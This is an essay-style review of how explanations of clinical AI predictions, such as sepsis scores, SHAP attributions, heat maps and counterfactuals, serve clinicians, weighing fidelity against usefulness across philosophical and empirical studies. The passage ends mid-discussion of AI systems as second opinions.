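# What explanations should do for clinicians who must act on AI predictions

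## What a clinician receives from a predictive model

A clinical prediction model uses the data a hospital has recorded about a patient to estimate something the staff do not yet know, such as whether a mole is cancerous or whether an infection will damage the kidneys by evening. Older models were point scores that a nurse could add up on paper. Many newer ones are built with machine learning, in which a computer fits the model to thousands of past cases, and the result can be too complex for anyone to understand by reading it. Developers therefore often add an explanation, which is information given with the output to show why the model produced it or what supports it. Building such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

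### One patient, one score

These models are often built to predict sepsis, organ damage caused by the body's faulty response to an infection, because antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they start. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the electronic records company Epic, gives each patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. A higher score means more risk, but the score is "not an absolute probability" (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*), so a score of 40 does not mean that 40 in 100 such patients will develop sepsis.

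Each health system chooses the score at which the model interrupts a clinician with an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the Epic model through 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. With those settings, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Depending on the site, 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis.

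Most alerts are wrong, so the clinician has to work out whether this one is. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinicians receive alerts from COMPOSER, a sepsis model used in two emergency departments in San Diego. When a nurse opens the chart of a high-risk patient, an alert appears with the model's top reasons for it. The nurse can reply that there is no sign of infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. More than half of the replies were that a doctor would be notified. The doctor must then choose between starting antibiotics, ordering tests and waiting, and is responsible for that choice.

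### Models a person can follow, and the rest

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow directly how it turns inputs into an output. Logistic regression, the usual example in medicine, multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A short decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, is also interpretable. For more complicated models, developers use post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the prediction.

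The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, a relatively simple method. The second combines many decision trees and draws on 66 inputs, too much for anyone to trace at the bedside. The second version also separated septic from non-septic patients better at all four sites that Wong and colleagues studied, but its complexity may not be the only reason, since the sites had tuned it to their own patients and Epic had fixed known faults in the old design. The first version's simplicity would have done little to help clinicians follow it anyway, because both versions are proprietary and people can follow a model only if its owner lets them see how it works.

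### An attribution, worked through

The most common post hoc explanation of a risk score is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the prediction. Here is an example for a 74-year-old man on a surgical ward. The patient, model and numbers are invented.

| Input | Effect on estimated risk | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (average patient) | | 12% |
| Lactate | +14 points | 26% |
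| Low blood pressure | +10 points | 36% |
| Age | +6 points | 42% |
| Recent surgery | −2 points | 40% |

The hospital's alert threshold is 30%, so this patient triggers an alert. The shares often appear on screen as coloured bars. In the sepsis calculator from *Identification and Validation of an Explainable Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2025), inputs that raise the estimated risk of sepsis are shown in red and those that lower it in blue.

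SHAP, the most popular method for tree-based models in healthcare, calculates these shares with a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It measures how much the estimate changes when a given input is added, and averages that change over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose that lactate alone would raise this man's risk from 12% to 24%, that blood pressure alone would raise it to 20%, and that both together would raise it to 36%. Lactate then adds 12 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, an average of 14. Blood pressure adds 8 or 12, an average of 10. Age and surgery, in this simple case, add the same amount whatever the order. The shares always sum to the difference between the baseline and the prediction.

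It is useful for the doctor to know that the alarm is based mostly on lactate and blood pressure. If the man's blood pressure dropped because he has just had an epidural, which the model may not take into account, the doctor has a reason to discount part of the score.

The attribution does not show that lowering the lactate would lower the risk. Lactate builds up in the blood when, among other causes, tissues are short of oxygen, and the +14 reflects only that patients with high lactate developed sepsis more often in the data. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* that these methods bring out correlations, which are usually not causes. In their models of patients deteriorating on a ward, one of the strongest inputs was the number of vital signs that staff had recorded, presumably because nurses check more often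 on a patient who worries them. Taking fewer measurements would not lower that patient's risk. Likewise, the −2 for surgery does not mean that an operation protects against infection.

The attribution also does not show whether the lactate reading is accurate. If a blood sample sits too long before analysis, its lactate level can read falsely high, and the model would give the false reading the same 14 points.

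The explanation also doesn't show how reliable the model is for patients like this one. The row for age shows that being 74 raised the estimate, but not whether estimates are less accurate at that age. The Epic model's are. Tuttle and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 25, it wrongly flagged about 32% of hospital stays without sepsis among patients over 69, compared with about 12% across all ages. (Their study is a preprint from one hospital network, which had not tuned the model to its own patients.) A doctor needs that figure to decide how much weight to give the 40%, and dividing the 40% into shares doesn't provide it. COMPOSER, described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021), addresses part of this problem by comparing each new case with those it learned from and labeling unfamiliar ones "indeterminate"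 instead of scoring them.

### Other forms of explanation

A heat map is a feature attribution for images. It colours the regions of an X-ray or a skin photograph that most affected the output. It shows where the model was sensitive, but not what it detected there. If a patch over the lower left lung is bright, the model could have been responding to fluid, a rib shadow, or a smudge on the film.

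A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. The standard method, which *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) traces to work by Wachter and colleagues, is to find the closest case that flips the model's answer. For the man on the surgical ward, it might read: with an ordinary lactate, the risk would have been 24% and there would have been no alert. The figure is 24%, not 40 minus 14, because low blood pressure adds only 8 points without the raised lactate. Subtracting a share from the total is a natural way to read an attribution, but it can give the wrong answer. The preprint rightly faults attributions for being unable to answer "what if", but a counterfactual answers it only for the model. It doesn't show whether the man himself would be safer with a lower lactate. For images, *Explainable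 Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) adds that it is hard to generate an altered tissue slide that still looks like something a body could produce.

Software can also show the outcomes of past patients with similar records, perhaps five of them. Pathologists already work this way when they compare an ambiguous slide with familiar ones. The value of the comparison depends heavily on how the software measures similarity, and two patients can have the same outcome after very different illnesses.

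The newest form of explanation is the written rationale. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write out step-by-step reasoning alongside its answer, known as a chain-of-thought explanation. It reads like a colleague's note, but its fluency is not evidence that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

### Fidelity and stability

That last worry is about fidelity, or faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. An engineer can test it by changing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and watching the prediction. If a display credits lactate with 14 points, but changing the lactate value barely changes the prediction, something is wrong with the display. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so fidelity is hardly a concern there, but it is always a concern with post hoc methods. SHAP, for example, can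 mislead when inputs are strongly correlated, as vital signs tend to be.

Stability is the other technical property that matters. A stable explanation changes little when nothing clinically relevant has changed, such as when the heart rate is 91 instead of 90, or when engineers retrain the same model from a different random start.

Brankovic and colleagues used records from Australian hospitals to test how well explanations agree. They trained two kinds of complex model five times to predict which ward patients would trigger an emergency alert within eight hours, then applied SHAP and a second attribution method. The explanations agreed on the single most important input in 84% of cases, on the top two in 20%, and on the top three in fewer than 3%. A screen that lists three reasons would therefore have shown a different three for almost every patient, depending on choices the clinician never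 sees. Some of this disagreement is less alarming than it sounds, because the models differed as well as the explanation methods, and vital signs move together, so two different lists can reflect the same clinical problem.

The same researchers compared the top-ranked input with the vital sign that later triggered the emergency alert. Among correct predictions, the two matched in 48% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and method. This match rate does not measure fidelity, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Many of the mismatches came from explanations that ranked length of stay first. If the model did rely on length of stay, those explanations were faithful, but they did little to help a doctor work out what was about to go wrong.

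### What a clinician might use an explanation for

An explanation could do several different jobs on that surgical ward. It could help the doctor catch an error, such as a lactate value that belongs to another patient. When the doctor and the model disagree, it could let the doctor compare the model's grounds with their own. It might also help the doctor choose an action, or justify the decision afterwards to the patient's family or to a colleague on the next shift. A trainee might learn from it which signs tend to occur together before a patient deteriorates. An attribution that is useful for comparing judgements may be useless for choosing an action, for the reasons given in the lactate example. Researchers disagree over whether to judge an explanation by how well it does such jobs or by properties like fidelity.

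*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) is an early interview study of ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care staff imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not suspected was at risk, and the emergency staff imagined a patient who looked well but whom the software ranked as high-risk. The clinicians saw explanation mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables lay behind the prediction, how certain the model was, and what change in the patient over time had triggered the prediction. They thought similar past cases could help with diagnosis but found them unappealing under time pressure. One senior emergency doctor said "we are going to be nervous" if the model departed from the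 clinical protocol for no known reason.

Those ten participants were talking about imaginary tools, and most already knew something about machine learning. In later interviews, however, most of the clinicians in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), a study of software that reads heart tracings, did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its answer as long as it was highly accurate. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia, who valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar cases and expected to need them less as they got used to a tool. The researchers also showed them two conflicting explanations of the same alert, which did not much bother them as long as the alert was right. The alert was always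 right in the exercise, so the interviews do not show how a plausible explanation of a wrong alert would have affected their decisions. Finding that out requires an experiment that records whether clinicians follow the advice when it is wrong.

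## Whether a good explanation is a property of the model or a service to its user

An experiment that records whether clinicians follow wrong advice tests the explanation as a tool, and not everyone agrees that this is the right test. In Brankovic and colleagues' study, the explanations that ranked length of stay first may have been faithful to the model, but they were little use to a doctor. On the technical view they would then be good explanations, because an explanation only has to describe the model accurately, whoever reads it. They would be poor ones on the functional account, which holds that an explanation is good only to the extent that it serves a stated purpose for a stated user. Other writers think this is the wrong argument to have. Some hold that a thoroughly tested model needs no explanation, and others that clinicians need reasons to rely on the system as a whole more than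 reasons for any single output.

### Faithful to the model, whoever reads it

The technical view is attractive because engineers can check fidelity without recruiting doctors, and easily persuaded readers can't raise the score.

If a good explanation must accurately represent how the model reached its output, most of the explanations that clinicians now receive fall short. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin as saying that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", because they misrepresent how the model reached its output. Rudin would use interpretable models instead. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, agree that a model's own workings generally explain its output more accurately than an approximation does, but note that for many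 tasks the simpler, interpretable models predict less well.

Holm replies to Rudin that an inaccurate description can still explain. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, but an engineer can still use the law to work out how heating a sealed tank will change the pressure. A simplified account of a complex model could be useful in the same way. Holm admits that explanation methods don't yet meet the standard of tested scientific models like this one. By making the comparison, Holm also concedes much to the functional account, since whether an inaccuracy is harmful depends on the inference someone wants to draw.

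High fidelity isn't enough either. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, imagine a model that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images. Its rule is simply that activity in a certain set of pixels makes a jam more likely. This description of the model is equally accurate and simple whatever the pixels show, but its usefulness varies. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, knowing the rule helps nobody. If they show the turn-off onto a main road to the junction, a traffic planner can see why the rule works and can predict that roadworks on that road might break it. If they show a car park on the other side of the city, the planner knows what the model responds to but not why it matters.

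A faithful explanation can leave the reader with a false belief. A clinician reading a heat map has to guess what the model detected in the bright region, and Holm notes that people tend to assume it was whatever they already think important. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over a shadow that worries her will probably assume that the model based its prediction on the shadow. Holm suggests adding text that names the features, which would make this mistake less likely if the text were accurate.

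### Explanations for someone, for some purpose

The idea that an explanation depends on who is asking is older than machine learning. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treated explanations as answers to why-questions and argued that context determines what information a why-question calls for. "Why did this patient trigger an alert?" could mean why this patient rather than the one in the next bed, or why now rather than an hour ago, and a good answer to one question may not answer the other. Daniel Wilkenfeld went further in "Functional explaining" (2014), defining an explanation as whatever produces the right kind of understanding under the right circumstances. His definition, which Nyrup and Robinson adopt, doesn't require an explanation to contain anything in particular, such as a cause or a law of nature.

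Nyrup and Robinson define understanding something as being able to draw the inferences that a purpose requires. Someone who has memorised a textbook on computers but can't infer from it why a particular computer has stopped working doesn't understand computers. A person may understand a fridge well enough to keep food fresh but not well enough to repair it.

They define a model or prediction as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences that the purposes at hand require. They argue that it makes no sense to call one system more explainable than another without naming an audience and a purpose. The purposes come from the people discussing whether the system is explainable, and may differ from what the audience wants. Those people might be a hospital committee deciding what its doctors should be able to do with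 the system.

Nyrup and Robinson apply this to a model from a military hospital in Beijing, which predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. It was 88% accurate on external test data, and it correctly predicted the recovery of seven of eight patients whom doctors had scored so low that their families could legally have withdrawn life support. The model is a weighted sum of nine inputs, some of which measure activity in named brain regions, and its developers said it had "good interpretability".

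Fidelity is hardly an issue with a model like this, so on the technical view there is little more to ask about whether its explanation is good. For Nyrup and Robinson, that still depends on the explanation's purpose. A neuroscientist can easily compare the model with other research, because it is simple and its inputs are things neuroscientists already study. A doctor deciding whether to adopt it at a hospital with a different population has a harder task, because one of its main predictors is activity in a brain network that also varies with depression, antidepressants, childhood poverty and experience of meditation. Nobody knows whether such differences would make the predictions less accurate.

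A doctor at the bedside may also have to weigh the model's prediction against other evidence. Suppose the model predicts that a patient won't recover, but a blood test for some enzyme suggests otherwise. How much the test should count depends partly on whether the enzyme comes from the same brain activity that the model already measures, and the doctor can't tell this from the nine weights. Nyrup and Robinson add that some of the skill of weighing such evidence comes only with practice, so no explanation could supply all of it.

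A defender of the technical view can reply that the explanation of the model is complete and that these doctors lack knowledge of neuroscience. That's fair, and Nyrup and Robinson don't insist that the missing information would count as an explanation of the model. They also think the remedy may be a simpler system or better training instead of more information. But if a hospital asked for an explainable model and received this one, its doctors still couldn't weigh the model's output against a blood test.

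Part of the disagreement is over the word "explanation". Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, argue that researchers slide between its technical and everyday senses, and end up building things that meet a formal definition but don't do what users expected. They would judge an explanation by its role, by what its audience already knows, and by what the system can report about its own workings. In their example, a doctor who receives a warning of possible heart failure needs the relevant factors in order of importance, a comparison with other patients, and some idea of how the outlook would change if those factors did. An engineer debugging the same system needs an explanation much closer to its internal workings.

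Gilpin and colleagues keep fidelity on their list of things to check, and one of their examples shows why. A heat map of a cancer scan highlights the name of the hospital because the model has learned to associate that hospital with the diagnosis. The map accurately shows what a bad model relies on, which makes it very useful to an engineer. An unfaithful map that highlighted the tumour would have looked better to everyone but hidden the fault.

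### Whether a tested model needs explaining

The philosopher Alex London doubts that clinicians need explanations of this kind. In a 2019 article, quoted at length in *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022), he points out that doctors' knowledge of causes is often fragmentary. They prescribe some drugs because trials show that the drugs help, even though nobody knows how they work. London thinks patients suffer when people put explaining how a treatment works ahead of carefully testing whether it works.

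Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 article on the "false hope" of current methods for explaining medical AI. As Holm describes their position, post hoc explanations can help in developing fair and reliable systems but shouldn't be used to justify relying on an individual output. They want that reliance justified by rigorous validation in many different populations, with evidence that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups don't fare worse.

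Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, also writing in 2021, object that methods for making a model transparent are themselves opaque. A post hoc explanation often comes from a second algorithm, so a doctor who was unsure whether to trust the first must also decide whether to trust the second. They would instead examine how developers built and tested the system, including whether it works on new data, how it compares with alternatives, and whether experts contributed to the design.

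In Holm's account, the dispute is over when a clinician is justified in using the output of a black box, a model too complex for people to follow. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she also receives a post hoc explanation. On the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed the kind of tests that drugs and devices must pass. Holm defends the Explanation View, but only for decisions that doctor and patient should make together. He borrows an example in which an AI system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate and what the side effects are, but not why this operation is more likely to have good results than the alternatives, so she can't weigh the advice against what matters to her.

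The example is a good argument that doctors owe this woman reasons, but a weaker one for post hoc explanations, which might not supply the reasons she needs. A feature attribution might list tumour size as the largest contribution to the ranking, and she still wouldn't know why losing both breasts gives her better odds than a smaller operation. She might learn that from trials comparing the operations. Holm claims only that explanation methods could in principle provide what she needs.

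The comparison with drugs is also weak because a pill acts on the body whatever the prescriber thinks of it, while a prediction has no effect until somebody acts on it. An accurate model may fail to help because clinicians ignore it, or do harm because they follow it when it is wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues' standard, better outcomes for patients, deals with this problem. But a trial that meets this standard tests the model together with whatever appears on the screen, so an explanation that changes what doctors do is part of the treatment being tested.

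Validation also describes how a model performs over many patients, but the doctor has one patient in front of her. Amann and colleagues compare AI with laboratory tests. Doctors know in general how a blood test works, but they can't find out why it gave a particular result. With AI they often can. Amann and colleagues think doctors should use these explanations to look for signs that a prediction is false, and would accept good performance alone only where no explanation is possible.

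London's side answers that looking at explanations helps only if those of wrong predictions differ noticeably from those of right ones. If they don't, reading them takes time and adds nothing to what validation has already established. The two camps seem to disagree mainly about whether there is such a difference, and only experiments can settle that.

### Reasons to rely on the system here

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) presents both sides, including the argument that clinicians don't need a detailed explanation of each recommendation if they are "comfortably satisfied" that the technology is accurate and reliable. But how does a clinician in a particular hospital become satisfied?

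Theunissen and Browning don't think an accuracy figure is enough for clinicians who must act on a prediction. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs. In the field, many photographs were blurred, dark or off-centre, and the system was far less effective on them or couldn't process them at all. It became a burden on the nurses who had to use it.

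They don't think a post hoc explanation can do it either. They discuss a well-known model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Doctors found this absurd, since pneumonia is especially dangerous for someone with asthma. But the prediction was correct, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients faster and more aggressively. A feature attribution would have shown asthma lowering the estimate, which was what puzzled the doctors. They needed to know that the model predicts what happens to patients who receive the care hospitals normally give them, so a low score is no reason to withhold that care. This argument slightly undervalues attributions, because a doctor who saw only the score might never have noticed that asthma was lowering it, and so might never have asked why.

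Theunissen and Browning propose an "institutional explanation", in which the people who build and run a system give clinicians reasons to rely on it in their own setting. It would cover what the developers wanted the system to do, what data they trained it on, how clinicians influenced the design, how well it works in practice, and when somebody will next check it. They compare it with consent to surgery, which a patient gives because she already trusts the training, licensing and oversight behind the surgeon, not because the consent form is convincing.

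Clinicians do seem to want information of this kind. Nyrup and Robinson describe a sepsis tool whose developers found that clinicians had little interest in what had caused a patient's sepsis, since the cause wouldn't change the treatment. The clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it could support. Theunissen and Browning give an anecdote in which such information was missing. A friend of one of them had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when the staff, relying on a prediction system, pressed her to have another round. They couldn't tell her how the developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable for, or when anyone had last evaluated it.

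Institutional explanations can also go out of date. Early in the covid pandemic, many hospitals adopted a model from Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think using the model untested was arguably defensible when doctors had little else to guide them, but not eight months later, when the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed.

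Much of this applies the functional account to one purpose, deciding whether to rely on a system. Its limitation is that every patient's doctor gets the same explanation. That explanation could warn doctors if a model were less accurate for older patients, such as the 74-year-old man on the surgical ward, but it couldn't show them that his alarm rests partly on low blood pressure, which his epidural might have caused.

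### What doctors and patients prefer

If explanations should serve their users, designers need to know how those users differ. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the patient stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual explanations than the physicians did.

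Audiences also differ within medicine. A senior nurse whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed thought that junior staff, who are still learning, need explanations more than senior staff do. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) distinguishes between endoscopists, who may need to see where a lesion is and which features point to competing diagnoses; pathologists, who may need traceable evidence in the tissue; and patients, who need to know in plain language what the result means and whether it changes their options.

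Satisfaction alone does not justify giving mechanisms to doctors and counterfactuals to patients, because people can be satisfied with an explanation without being able to act on it. A counterfactual describes what would have changed the model's output, but a patient could easily take it as advice about how to improve her health, and she might be satisfied because of that misunderstanding. Outside medicine, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites an earlier study in which counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's predictions, compared with simpler explanations.

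Preferences also depend on things other than an explanation's content, such as its format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested explanations of cancer risk on members of the public and medical students. Participants felt they understood a simpler attribution method better than SHAP, and trusted it more. When format was taken into account, however, the simpler method beat SHAP's charts only when it was presented as text, which suggests that people mostly liked reading sentences.

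What people say they want also depends on how the question is worded. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) contrasts two studies of public preferences. A survey about skin care inferred patients' priorities from their choices between hypothetical systems, and explainability counted for more than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). When a British citizens' jury had to choose between a more accurate healthcare system and a more explainable one, 86% to 92% chose accuracy.

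Nyrup and Robinson's definition helps here because it is based on what an audience should be able to do rather than what it likes. For example, a patient might need to be able to contest a decision. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) reports a proposal by Ploug and a co-author that, for this purpose, patients should get information about how the system uses their personal data, its possible biases, its performance, and how far AI was involved in the decision. None of this information is a counterfactual, and a satisfaction survey might never have shown that patients need it.

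*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a similar gap among doctors. Of the 33 physicians surveyed, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. They gave the best ratings to a box drawn around the suspicious area together with a written report. Yet across all the types of explanation, half of the participants trusted AI diagnoses that were false. A doctor can therefore value explanations highly and still accept a wrong diagnosis that comes with one, though this figure doesn't prove that the explanations caused the trust, since some of the physicians might have believed the diagnosis without one.

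### The persuasive falsehood

The hardest objection to the functional account, which holds that explanations are good when they serve their purpose, is that it seems to count some made-up explanations as good. Suppose a hospital's doctors ignore an accurate model, and the hospital wants an explanation that will make them accept the model's advice. A plausible story with no connection to the model might achieve this better than the truth.

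The worry is realistic. Holm notes that many people expect explanations to make clinicians more willing to use AI. Gilpin and colleagues cite research from 1978 in which people were satisfied with "placebic" information, which has the form of an explanation but no content. They warn of systems that people trust but shouldn't, and class these with the "dark patterns" that web designers use to trick customers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes a study in which fluent explanations of wrong skin diagnoses persuaded people, though much less so if they had clinical training. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) calls this kind of problem the "white box paradox".

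Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised this objection against van Fraassen in a 1987 article, and Nyrup and Robinson adapt it to the coma model. The model predicts that a patient won't recover, and the relatives ask why. Suppose they believe in astrology, and the only purpose of answering is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. Then information about the position of the stars would count as a good explanation.

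Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but they think it is less damaging than it seems. An explanation that is good for one purpose needn't be good for another, just as a tall miner may be a short basketball player. In medicine, truth is almost always one of the purposes, and explanations that appeal to the stars don't serve it. If someone insists that a comforting story is the only aim, Nyrup and Robinson would criticize that aim as paternalistic and perhaps manipulative. They prefer to argue about the aim openly rather than settle the matter by defining a word. They also allow that a dying patient may sometimes need a meaningful story more than an accurate one.

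Their theory handles the hospital example better than the astrology example. It requires an explanation to improve someone's ability to draw inferences, and merely getting a doctor to click "accept" doesn't do that. A looser functional account, which allows any stated purpose, can't reject the hospital example on these grounds and needs another reply.

Some purposes require fidelity and others don't. An engineer looking for faults needs to know what the model really did, while a trainee learning the early signs of deterioration may not. This distinction doesn't answer the objection, because winning acceptance is also a purpose, and fidelity isn't needed for it and may even get in the way.

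A stronger reply is that an explanation in a clinic must help the doctor make a correct decision, not a comfortable one. By that standard, the hospital's story fails whenever the model is wrong, because it leads the doctor to accept the mistake.

If all that matters is the number of correct decisions, a false explanation can be better than a faithful one. In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no decisions, a model is right 90 times. A doctor who believes a false explanation and always accepts the model's advice will also be right 90 times. If a faithful explanation instead leads her to catch 5 of the model's 10 errors but also to reject 12 of its 90 correct answers, she will be right 83 times.

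But the hospital can get those 90 correct decisions without a falsehood by showing doctors the model's record, as London would advise. If the model is that good, its record is a true reason to follow it. And if the patients change and the model is soon right only 70 times in 100, an up-to-date record will show the drop, while doctors who believe the story will go on accepting every prediction.

The purpose of an explanation is better stated as appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation that is equally convincing in both cases can't help a clinician tell them apart. A helpful explanation must include true information that bears on whether the particular output is right.

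An explanation can help a clinician by telling her something true that isn't about the model, such as that the blood sample sat too long before analysis. But if she is going to reason from the model's grounds for a prediction, the explanation needs fidelity, meaning that it must describe those grounds accurately. Suppose she dismisses an alert because it appears to rest on blood pressure, which an epidural has lowered. If the model in fact relied on lactate, her reason for dismissing the alert doesn't apply. The proposal that explanations should support reasoned disagreement therefore depends on fidelity, as does any legal rule that uses the explanation afterwards to decide who was at fault.

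## The proposal that explanations should let clinicians disagree for reasons

When a doctor disagrees with a model's recommendation, she can defer to it, ignore it, or assess the grounds for it. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that designers of medical AI should make it possible for her to assess those grounds. They focus on what the doctor could gain from explanations, setting aside the argument many ethicists have made that it is patients who need them, for instance to give informed consent.

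Lim and colleagues propose that explanations should support critical engagement, which means assessing the reasons behind an output and keeping or changing one's own judgement in light of them. People do this when they argue with friends about films or politics. One person gives a conclusion and the premises for it, and the other checks whether the premises support it. A model usually can't respond to objections or change its output when an objection is good. Lim and colleagues don't think it has to, because someone can think critically about the advice in a letter without replying to it.

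### Which systems qualify

Lim and colleagues call a system's decision-making transparent to a practitioner if and only if some feature of the process makes it practical for her, given her training and resources, to know "the epistemically relevant elements of the process". They mean any information that could make a difference to her goals, such as treating a patient well. A system that only a software engineer could follow would therefore not be transparent to a nurse.

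The proposal so far is close to the functional account, but Lim and colleagues add a condition about fidelity. Interpretable models meet it, but a complex model does so only if it comes with a post hoc explanation that closely matches how the model works. A looser explanation may still give the doctor useful information, but Lim and colleagues warn that their arguments may not apply as well to it.

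Lim and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no post hoc explanation of a model worth using is faithful enough, or the faithful ones are too complicated for anyone to read. They take no position on whether this is true.

They conclude only that the value of critical engagement gives a hospital a reason to prefer transparent models, and that greater accuracy or efficiency could outweigh this reason. They don't claim that using an opaque model is wrong, or even that a transparent one is better all things considered.

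### An overlooked fact, a conflict and a hunch

Lim and colleagues make their argument with three invented cases. In one, a doctor plans to give treatment X, but a transparent model recommends treatment Y. She inspects the model and sees that it relied partly on the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that people of this ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind.

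Lim and colleagues admit that the patient would also have received Y if the doctor had simply followed a black box's recommendation. With the explanation, however, she learned something she can use again. The explanation only pointed her to ethnicity, and she had to find out why it mattered. Lim and colleagues also imagine her discovering that the model was wrong to link the condition with ethnicity, which would have given her a good reason to keep to X.

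They also give a real example of learning from a model. An AI system predicted outcomes for cardiac arrest patients on a machine that circulates and oxygenates blood outside the body. Its predictions drew attention to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and researchers included creatinine in a new score for deciding who should have the treatment. That is a real discovery, but a doctor with one patient in front of her may not have the time that researchers developing a score have to check a surprising association.

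In another case, the doctor again prefers X and the model recommends Y, but the model is a black box with a better record than human doctors. If she keeps to X, she knowingly chooses the treatment that is less likely to be right, which Lim and colleagues think may be arrogant and irresponsible. If she switches to Y, she gives up her own judgement without knowing what is wrong with it. They think she then loses some of her integrity, meaning loyalty to her own convictions. They cite the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that requiring people to act against their convictions alienates them from what they do. She will also find it hard to account for her decision, because she can say that the model recommended Y but not why Y is better than X. She may be tempted to make up a reason, and could deceive both herself and her patient.

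The two sides of this dilemma aren't equally serious. A worse treatment harms the patient, while a loss of integrity mainly harms the doctor, and most patients would presumably want her to switch. Doctors also go against their own hunches when they follow clinical trial results, and few feel alienated by it, because the trial is itself a reason. London would say the same of a model's record. But the record is a weaker reason than it looks, because a model's overall accuracy doesn't settle whether the model or the doctor is more likely to be right when they disagree.

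Transparency wouldn't always resolve her dilemma either. If she can see the model's grounds for Y and finds them unconvincing, keeping to X could still be the worse choice, because the model has the better record. Lim and colleagues say that she may reject the advice of a model that is right 95% of the time if she decides that it has made a mistake and that she knows more about the situation. That is sensible only if she is good at recognising the model's mistakes, and an invented case can't show whether seeing the grounds makes doctors good at this.

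In the remaining case, the clinician and the model agree. A patient comes to a clinic with difficulty breathing, and the nurse suspects cardiac arrest rather than, say, an asthma attack, but can't explain why. An AI model also predicts cardiac arrest, and its explanation points to a breathing pattern associated with it. The nurse can now act with more confidence, tell others why, and watch for the same pattern in future patients.

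Lim and colleagues write that people often misjudge the reasons for a conclusion they already accept. If the nurse and the model agreed but were both wrong, a plausible explanation could make the mistake harder to catch.

### The model as a second opinion

The argument about the black box comes from a debate about second opinions. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, ask whether an AI system could replace the colleague whom a doctor consults about a diagnosis. Two doctors are normally peers, so if they disagree about the same evidence, each has some reason to doubt herself. The doctor in charge can't just dismiss her colleague's view. She has to justify her final diagnosis, and she does that by exchanging reasons with her colleague. One of them may persuade the other, or they may agree that they need another test.

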